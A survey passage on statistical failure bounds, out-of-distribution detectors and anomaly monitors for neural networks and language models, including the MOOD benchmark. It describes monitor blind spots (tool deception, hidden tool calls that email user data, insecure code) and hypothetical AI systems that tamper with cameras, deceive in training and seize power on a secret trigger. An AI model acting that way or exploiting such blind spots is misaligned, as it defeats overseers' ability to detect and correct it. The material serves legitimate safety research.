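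The calculation works for any network and any number of input dimensions, but the developer must not use the test inputs to build the system. If the developer finds failures and retrains the network until the test inputs pass, those inputs no longer support the bound. Someone also has to check P on every test input, which is easy for a limit on a steering command but takes much more work for a diagnosis that needs a doctor's opinion.

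### When the inputs change

Let p be the density of the test inputs and q the density of the inputs in use. Suppose that q(x) ≤ K · p(x) for every accepted x. Then

probability of failure in use = ∫ q(x) dx over F ≤ K · ∫ p(x) dx over F ≤ 3K/n.

With n = 1,000,000 and K = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million inputs. The developer would need a billion tests to bring the bound back down to three per million.

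The condition on K only has to hold inside A, so a density threshold can help. If the detector's density estimate is accurate, p(x) is at least the threshold t throughout A. If q never exceeds some maximum M, then K is at most M/t. In the earlier sensor example, the detector accepts readings with a density of at least 0.03, and the abnormal readings have a density of 0.04 everywhere in their range, so K is at most 0.04/0.03, or about 1.33. The detector accepts about 30% of abnormal readings, but after a million tests on normal readings without a failure, at most four in a million abnormal readings can be both accepted and mishandled.

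In high dimensions, K can be enormous. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian example, the inputs with half the standard deviation have 2^3072 (about 10^925) times the density of the normal inputs at the origin. A one-sided density threshold accepts the origin, which makes the bound useless. If the detector accepts only the shell where the normal samples lie, K is below 10^−900, because the narrower inputs practically never reach that shell.

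K is a ratio of densities, so it does not depend on the coordinates. But it is an assumption about future inputs that tests on normal data cannot confirm. The threshold also doesn't protect against failure if the density model is inaccurate. For example, when Glow accepts images of house numbers, the true density of photographs at those inputs may be close to zero even though the model's estimate is high.

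If an opponent always submits the same point, no finite K exists. The opponent's distribution puts all its probability on that point, while the test distribution has a density there but gives it zero probability. If P fails at that point, the failure rate is 100%, even if a million tests found no failures. Digital images have nonzero probabilities, so K is finite, but it is too large to be useful. At the average log-likelihood that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for new photographs, a single image has a probability of about 10^−3200, which makes K about 10^3200.

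### Adding up proven boxes

Sampling treats the network as a black box, but a verification program can also prove P on parts of the input space and add up their probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this for inputs with a known Gaussian distribution. They divide the input space into boxes, which they call hulls. A hull is safe if P holds everywhere in it and unsafe if P fails everywhere in it. When the input coordinates are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. If the hulls do not overlap, then

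total probability of safe hulls ≤ probability that P holds ≤ 1 − total probability of unsafe hulls.

Suppose x is a standard Gaussian, and the program proves that P holds for x between −6 and 3 and fails for x between 3.5 and 6. The probability of failure is then between 0.02% and 0.14%. Splitting the undecided interval from 3 to 3.5 and checking each piece would narrow this range. Unlike the sampling bound, this range does not carry a 5% chance of being wrong.

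The program repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability. It runs the network on random points in the box and favours those whose outputs are close to violating P. A regression tree then splits the box along the apparent boundary between safe and unsafe points, and the verifier CROWN tries to prove each part safe or unsafe. The random points only determine where to split, so a bad sample slows the program but cannot make the answer wrong. The program stops when the undecided boxes hold less than a chosen probability, and Li and colleagues prove that it eventually does. On benchmarks that included aircraft collision avoidance and a rocket-landing controller, the program was up to ten times faster than basic splitting methods.

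A detector can make the calculation easier, because any box that it provably rejects counts as safe. For images, a normalising flow could supply the distribution, with boxes drawn around its noise vectors. But dimension is again a problem, because splitting the range of each of VeriFlow's 100 noise coordinates in half gives 2^100 (about 10^30) boxes. A proof on the largest box inside VeriFlow's 1% level set would hardly change the bounds, because that box holds almost none of the probability.

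### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Language models have too many inputs and units for this approach. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) seek an estimate instead of a guaranteed range. They estimate how often a transformer (the standard design for language models) scores one particular token, or unit of text, highest as the next token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random Python code, with each token drawn independently.

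The true probabilities came from running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The test targets for each distribution were 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common and corrects for the change by weighting each one. Suppose an input has eight tokens, each independently "a" with probability 0.1, and the model fails only when all eight are "a". The failure probability is 10^−8. If we instead draw "a" with probability 0.5, about one input in 256 fails. Each failure gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)^8 = 2.56 × 10^−6, and all other draws count as zero, so the expected average over all draws is 10^−8, the true failure probability. With 65,536 draws, we would expect about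 256 failures, enough to estimate that probability with a relative error of about 6%.

Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One raises the probability of each token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the target's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

Activation extrapolation can estimate the chance of failure without finding an input that fails. It fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the failing region. The main version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine any first part with any second, so 65,536 real vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

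Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, and both families beat ordinary sampling. The version that treats tokens separately did best on the smaller models, and the random walk did best on the larger ones. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better still, but the team did not implement them. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work.)

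A weakness of importance sampling is that its estimate is zero if it never finds a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability, 2^−256.

Their loss function also becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know these probabilities in real use. They repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate.

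Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting, which estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, such as 10^−9 as nine successive chances of one in ten. The method starts with many random activation vectors and keeps those that bring the target token closest to the top score. It replaces the rest with copies of the ones it kept, changes the copies at random, and repeats this with a stricter cut-off.

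When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Activation extrapolation is therefore the more cautious choice for a safety check, but its estimates are still not upper bounds. Multilevel splitting also depends on a density fitted to the activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to tails that this density did not fit.

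### Replacing samples with calculation

ARC's later work tries to calculate failure rates from the weights. This is simple for a single unit. If z is a standard Gaussian, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that, for any network, some such calculation can match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. Where a network has a lot of structure, the calculation could do much better than sampling. Suppose a failure requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of failure is then 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes roughly 3 million samples, whereas estimating the failure rate directly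 takes roughly 10^18.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carried out this programme for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or ordinary fully connected networks) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm passes a description of the whole input distribution through the network layer by layer, using means, covariances and higher-order corrections for departures from a Gaussian shape. They prove that, for a fixed depth and sufficient width, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

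In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling. With four layers it was 10 to 100 times lower, but with eight, the most detailed version tested did worse than sampling. In a test on rare events, the method had a computing budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples. For probabilities near two in a million, its typical error was below 30%, while sampling with that budget would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

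These guarantees are for untrained networks. Training gives a network its useful behaviour and any hidden failures, and a researcher at ARC acknowledges that the group doesn't yet have a non-trivial example where it fully understands how to use the structure that training produces. The group has also done little work on real input distributions.

Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former ARC researcher, doubts that the approach will become useful. Suppose that a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Assuming independence gives 8 × 10^−12, but unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. That correlation is a fact about the people who write prompts, so the weights may contain no information about it. ARC's answer is that an estimate only needs to reflect what the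 model itself "knows". Matolcsi was never able to find out exactly what that means. (ARC has since revised much of its research programme.)

One of Matolcsi's examples, which he credits to ARC's founder Paul Christiano, shows why even a perfect estimate might not help. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has made public. Finding the primes is far beyond current computers, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Suppose a model behaves well until a prompt contains the correct factors and then tries to seize power. Developers do not know the factors, so they cannot test the model on them. If they try 1,024 random bits, the chance of getting one of the factors is about 10^−308. A correct estimate of the failure rate would be equally small, and training the model to reduce it would have practically no effect. But if someone factors the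 number and enters the result, the model will still try to seize power.

A density detector would probably not help, because the factors look like any other long numbers. If it accepts prompts containing random 309-digit numbers, it has no statistical basis for rejecting this one. A proof that no accepted input fails would rule out the problem, but the verification program would have to account for the factors without access to them. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but he knows of no proposed solution.

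### Rejecting inputs where candidate functions disagree

Another kind of guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs in use and needs no bound on K. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) assume that the same function, from a known class C, gives the correct labels in training and in use. Their algorithm receives labelled training inputs from a distribution P and unlabelled test inputs from any distribution Q. It trains a classifier h, then looks for another function c in C that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees on many test inputs. It rejects every input where c and h disagree, and repeats the search until it can find no such function.

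For example, suppose that a machine is faulty whenever a reading exceeds an unknown limit. All training readings below 2 were labelled "normal", all those above 3 were labelled "faulty", and none fell in between. The classifier h puts the limit at 2.5. A limit of 2.9 fits the training data equally well, so if many test readings lie between 2.5 and 2.9, the algorithm rejects that range. But it accepts a reading of 100, because every limit between 2 and 3 gives it the label "faulty". A density detector would reject the same reading because it is far from the training data. Which decision is better depends on whether the class C, here the set of rules with a single limit, contains the true rule. If a reading of 100 means that the sensor has broken, the label "faulty" is wrong and the algorithm should have rejected the reading.

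The guarantee is that, with high probability,

(share of P rejected) + (share of Q accepted and mislabelled) ≤ ε, where ε is about √(d/n).

Here n is the number of training inputs and also the number of test inputs. The VC dimension d measures how flexible C is. It is the size of the largest set of points that functions in C can label in every possible way. For limits on a line, d is 1, so with a million examples ε is about one in a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When P and Q are the same, as in ordinary learning, ε would be about d/n, or one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable when P and Q can differ. For a network with millions of weights, d can also be in the millions, in which case a million examples give no useful bound.

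The impossibility results for OOD detection do not apply here, because the algorithm does not have to determine which distribution an input came from. It may also reject most inputs from Q. If P and Q do not overlap, rejecting every test input satisfies the guarantee.

This approach can handle an opponent who repeats a single point. If the true limit is 2.8 and the opponent submits 2.6 thousands of times, h mislabels it every time. But a limit of 2.7 fits the training data and disagrees with h at 2.6, so the algorithm rejects the point. The algorithm can do this only because it sees the test inputs before deciding what to reject. If the opponent switches to a new point after that decision, the guarantee no longer applies. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest uses where a delay is acceptable, such as a daily review of uploaded images.

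The amount of computation required is a bigger obstacle. To find c, the algorithm needs a procedure that takes any labelled dataset and returns the function in C that makes the fewest errors on it. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding this function is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Ordinary network training may find a good function, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

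A later variant of the problem, testable learning with distribution shift, lets the algorithm reject the whole test set instead of individual inputs. The algorithm must accept if the test distribution Q is the same as the training distribution P, and if it accepts, its error on Q must be small. Klivans and colleagues prove that, if P can be any distribution, this is no easier than rejecting individual inputs, up to polynomial factors. Their method uses the difference between P and Q detected in a rejected test set to build a weak test for single inputs, then combines many weak tests to divide the input space into regions. It rejects a region if test inputs are at least 1/ε times as likely as training inputs to fall there, or 100 times for ε = 1%.

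Therefore, no known algorithm is fast for halfspaces when P is arbitrary. A halfspace labels an input by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. A fast algorithm for this case would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning logical formulas. Assumptions about the training data make the problem easier. If the training inputs are Gaussian, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm for halfspaces whose running time is a power of the number of input dimensions. The exponent grows with log(1/ε), so reducing ε from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the exponent.

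Klivans and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for halfspaces, which are only as complex as a single network unit. The algorithm works for any P and Q, provided that it can get the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the test set. It estimates the direction of the hyperplane from these labels and accepts only inputs far enough from the hyperplane that a small error in the estimate can't change their label. It then rescales the remaining training inputs to move more of them away from the hyperplane and repeats the process.

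## How well do these detectors monitor language models?

A language model's input is a string of tokens, so a detector has to accept or reject strings instead of points in a continuous space. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) applies the density rule directly to strings, defining a string as OOD if its probability under the distribution of normal inputs is below a threshold. For strings of a given length, the accepted region is a finite set, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on its size.

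### Counting the accepted strings

An autoregressive language model trained on normal text gives each string x a probability p(x). Longer strings have lower probabilities, so detectors usually average over the length. Suppose that a detector accepts a string of n tokens if −(1/n) log p(x), its average cost per token, is at most h nats. (Perplexity is e raised to this average, so the rule is a perplexity threshold of e^h.) Every accepted string then has a probability of at least e^(−nh). The probabilities of all strings of length n add up to at most 1, so

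number of accepted strings ≤ e^(nh).

If a detector accepts 100-token strings only when the model's average loss is at most 2 nats per token, it can accept at most e^200 of them, or about 7 × 10^86. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 strings of this length, so the detector accepts fewer than one in 10^413.

The true number may be lower, but it is still vast. If half of the model's 100-token outputs have an average negative log-probability between 1.5 and 2 nats per token, each of them has a probability of at most e^(−150), so there must be at least e^150/2 of them, or about 7 × 10^64. No program can check that many strings one at a time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a model's possible outputs.

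A proof would need an over-approximation, such as a box around the vectors that represent several tokens, but most points in such a box represent no token. Developers of large language models therefore rely mostly on measured detection rates.

### What averaging hides

Averaging over tokens can hide a short anomaly. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token conversation each have a negative log-likelihood of 7 nats and the rest have 2, the average rises only from 2 to 2.1.

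Detectors that use activations have a similar problem. A common method averages the vectors of all the tokens in a string and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which every normal string has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD string has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of string average to about (0, 0), so the detector can't separate them.

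The method learns a vector w and gives more weight to tokens that point in its direction. With w = (1, 1) and strong weighting, a normal string is represented by its token near (1, 1), whose dot product with w is 2. Both tokens of an OOD string have a dot product near 0, so the two kinds of string are easy to tell apart. With no weighting, the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

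Hofmann and colleagues tested the new method on a model that summarises BBC news, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal articles. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector accepted 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the new method accepted 13%. Averaged over four out-of-distribution collections, its false-acceptance rate was 4.7%, compared with 28% for the best earlier method. On a translation model, however, the rate fell only from 77% to 70%.

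### The MOOD benchmark

An input can be unfamiliar but harmless, such as a recipe sent to a news summariser. Developers of chat models worry more about unsafe conversations of a kind they did not foresee. MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026, measures how well monitors detect these conversations.

Commercial safety classifiers have seen so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find one that is new to them. MOOD therefore comes with a restricted training set, and its developers train their own classifiers on it to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Seven test sets contain failures that the training set leaves out:

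- Jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a harmful request, for instance with a simple cipher.
- Tool deception, in which the assistant misuses its software tools or misreports their results. In one case it announces that a playlist is ready after the tool has returned an error.
- Hidden tool calls, such as emailing the user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is prime.
- Insecure code.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a concealed harmful aim.
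- Extreme flattery.
- Controlling advice, which nudges users towards actions that harm them.

To check that these failures were new, the developers had a language model compare the conversations in every set with a description of the relevant failure. At least 92% of the conversations in each test set matched, compared with at most 8% of the training conversations. Most of the training matches were mistakes by the language model.

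The developers combined the classifier with four types of OOD detector. The first computes the perplexity of the conversation under a model trained on safe conversations. The second computes the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's activations from its activations on safe conversations. The third is an ensemble that takes the highest score from five classifiers, which the developers hoped would disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The fourth prompts an instruction-following model to report its uncertainty about the conversation.

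For perplexity, Mahalanobis distance and stated uncertainty, the combined score is the classifier's score plus λ times the detector's score. The developers chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they used no data from the seven test sets to choose it. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for a classifier built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The last row is calculated from the seven test sets.

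| Unsafe conversations | Classifier | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Tool deception | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
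| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Average recall rises from 39% to about 45%, but this includes the familiar kinds, where there was little room for improvement. On the seven unfamiliar kinds, recall rises from 31% to 39%. The ensemble's recall was 37.1%, slightly worse than a single classifier's, because its members nearly always agreed. Adding the uncertainty score gave 41.2%.

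A small classifier with OOD detectors can slightly outperform a much larger one without them. A classifier built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7% with both detectors, while one built on the 32-billion-parameter version, about 20 times larger, averaged 36.0% without them. But this depends on the model family. The smallest Gemma 2 classifier reached 34.8% with both detectors, less than the 40.4% that one about 13 times larger reached alone.

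### What the misses imply

No method detected 20% of the tool deception, hidden tool calls or insecure code. A monitor with both detectors accepts more than 97% of these conversations, so its acceptance doesn't show that the code is secure or that the assistant used its tools honestly.

Part of the reason is that these failures take up little of the conversation. Only a few tokens had high perplexity in the tool-deception examples, so averaging diluted their effect, whereas many did in the flattery examples. A mistake in code may not be improbable, since people often write insecure code.

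The activations also lose information. The developers plotted the activations of the Qwen2.5 32B classifier and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling advice lay along the same line, so adding the Mahalanobis distance improved the classifier relatively little on them. Insecure code and the two kinds of tool misuse lay farther from the line, and the relative improvement was larger for them. The developers suggest an explanation that amounts to feature collapse, which also occurs in image detectors.

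More varied training data helps classifiers catch some failures. A Gemma 2 9B classifier trained on all the test sets except scheming caught 82% of the scheming conversations, while six classifiers, each trained on one of the other sets, together caught 58%. On jailbreaks, however, the single classifier caught 61% and the six together caught 69%.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also flag harmless ones. The developers translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the training data. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut the share flagged to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. This fix needs few examples, but someone first has to establish that the new inputs are harmless.

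### Bounding the responses instead of the prompts

For a chatbot with a narrow purpose, a developer can get a guarantee without deciding which prompts are normal. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit the probability of each off-topic response, whatever the prompt. Their method, VALID, uses a capable language model L and a small guide model G trained only on text from the permitted domain. It works as follows:

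1. L proposes a response y to the prompt x.
2. The program computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives this response to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives the response without seeing the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a chosen limit, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

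The system can return y only if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). In one attempt, L proposes y with probability L(y|x), so the probability of proposing and accepting it is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T attempts,

probability of returning y ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker has optimised.

Suppose k = 5, T = 1 and the guide gives each token of a 50-token off-topic response a probability of 2^(−10) on average. Then G(y) = 2^(−500) and the bound is 2^(250 − 500), or about 5.5 × 10^(−76). If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L likely to give this response, the ratio is too high and the program rejects it. If L(y|x) is low enough for the response to pass, L almost never proposes it. For an on-topic response with a probability of 2^(−3) per token under the guide, the bound is above 1 and has no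 effect.

This check applies a density-ratio detector to outputs. The program checks the response after L produces it, so the developer doesn't need to describe the accepted prompts or analyze L. A proof about the input region would have to show that no accepted prompt leads to the response, however the network computes it.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic responses, the bound was below 10^(−10) for 95% of off-topic test responses. For medical questions, L was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and G had 184 million. The median bound on an off-topic response was about 10^24 times lower than the probability L gave it for an ordinary prompt.

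Tighter bounds make the system reject more correct answers. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, L alone answered 73.4% of questions correctly. With the bounds, Emde and colleagues counted only correct answers that the system would also accept. This score was 66.7% when they required a bound of 10^(−5) on every off-topic response in their test collection, and 47.7% when they required 10^(−10).

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it covers each response separately. At ten requests per second, a chatbot gives about 315 million responses a year, so it would give a particular response with a probability of 10^(−9) about once in three years. But there are vastly many off-topic responses. Adding up the bounds for all those with N tokens gives

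probability of any off-topic response of length N ≤ 2^(kN) · T · (total probability of these responses under G).

With k = 5, N = 50 and T = 1, this is below 1 only if the guide assigns these responses a total probability below about 5 × 10^(−76). Nobody can list all the responses to check. Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable and use a finite test collection instead.

Even for a single prompt, the total probability of a harmful response is hard to bound from above or below. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* steers generation towards harmful outputs to get a higher lower bound that is still rigorous. This bound can show that a model is more dangerous than sampling suggests, but it cannot show that the model is safe.

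VALID also doesn't check whether a response suits the prompt. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, but the guide may also accept it as an answer to how often one should shower. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot on the subject of medicine but can't ensure that its advice is correct.

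### Ordinary inputs and unusual reasons

Sometimes neither the input nor the output looks unusual, but the model produces the output for a different reason than before. Christiano proposed looking for such cases in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report.)

His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In all the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Later the model predicts the same picture for a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras. A detector that checks only the predicted picture does not flag this case.

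Christiano's plan is to find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why it predicts a diamond on the training data, and then to test whether that explanation still applies to a new input. Write f(x) for some measure of the model's output and E[f] for its average over the training data. For a new input x*, the method asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in training. A strange input can pass this test if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary input can fail it. A density over inputs does not make this distinction.

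Another of his examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Two sensors each monitor one cell. In training, the second sensor always fires exactly 200 steps after the first because a single moving pattern, called a glider, passes both. On a new input, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same delay. The detector has to distinguish these cases by examining the computation of a model that predicts the readings.

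ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. It suggested backdoors as a clean test, because they involve two known mechanisms. An attacker trains a model to behave normally except on inputs with a secret trigger, and the detector, given only normal examples, has to recognise the triggered inputs. The test is hardest if the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker chooses the backdoor.

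### Tests on "quirky" models

Practical tests have mostly used density scores on activations rather than explanations. EleutherAI, an AI research group, trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a fallible rule of thumb when it named Bob. A detector learned from easy questions that named Alice, then had to detect when the model was using Bob's rule on hard ones. In 2023 a simple method reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have succeeded just by detecting which name was in the prompt.

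Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use by giving each character 16 names and testing the detector on names it had not seen. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and text sentiment. Detection became harder on most subjects.

The table gives average AUROC values across subjects. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours.

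| Score on activations | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Best score with access to unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

No detector worked on every subject and model. On most arithmetic tasks, at least one detector had an AUROC of 1.000 on both models. On city populations, the average over all detectors was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to switch between Alice's and Bob's answers. On sentiment, the averages were 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama. The population questions were unusually difficult in one respect, because the correct answer was always "true" in Alice's easy examples and never in her hard ones. The detectors still performed well on Mistral despite the same change, so it can't fully explain Llama's result.

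The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, compared with 0.790 where their answers differ. This is encouraging because the detector detected a different mode of operation even when the output didn't reveal it. However, it may have detected traces of the names instead of a different way of reaching the answer.

Johnston and colleagues also fitted a normalising flow to Llama's activations, but the more flexible density again did not help. The flow's own density had an average AUROC of 0.581, compared with 0.737 for the Mahalanobis distance computed on the flow's output.

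Combining detectors seldom makes up for these failures. Across subjects and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, so the two tended to fail together. Scores based on how much each part of the network affects the answer were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply adding them to the activations did not improve detection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use needs better detectors and better tests. Nobody in these experiments tried to make the activations look normal, and activation monitors are generally less reliable when someone does.

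### Harmful and harmless novelty

Even a detector that recognised every new mechanism would have to distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can make this distinction.

Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and an AI system that protects it by building its own swarm. If the training data contain no such robots, the diamond stays in the vault for a new reason. He doubts that a detector could class this as normal and still class camera tampering as abnormal. He expects false alarms even when a thief uses a different kind of drill. Others at ARC also expected false alarms, but only in more outlandish situations. Matolcsi adds that without a working algorithm, it is unclear whether this disagreement has a definite meaning.

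ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI system protects the diamond honestly and someone deletes half of its actions, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras still agree. If the system tampers with two cameras and someone deletes one of those actions, one camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty vault. A program could predict what the cameras would show for many subsets of the actions and raise an alarm if they disagree for any subset.

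Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but raises several objections. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of actions, although he expects an efficient search could handle this. A system could also hire people to do all the tampering, so that deleting that one action removes the whole scheme and leaves no contradiction. ARC's answer is to delete parts of the explanation instead of whole actions, such as the step where the hired people tamper with one camera, but Matolcsi never understood how this would work.

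The method can also wrongly flag an honest system. If a thief tries to tamper with every camera and the system defends them all, deleting half of its defences produces contradictory pictures. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution.

Deliberate betrayal is also hard to detect because, in one sense, the model may be acting for the same reason as in training. For example, it might behave well in training because this helps it gain power later, then turn on its developers when that helps more. A detector that defines the usual reason narrowly would flag the betrayal along with many harmless novelties, and one that defines it broadly might let both pass.
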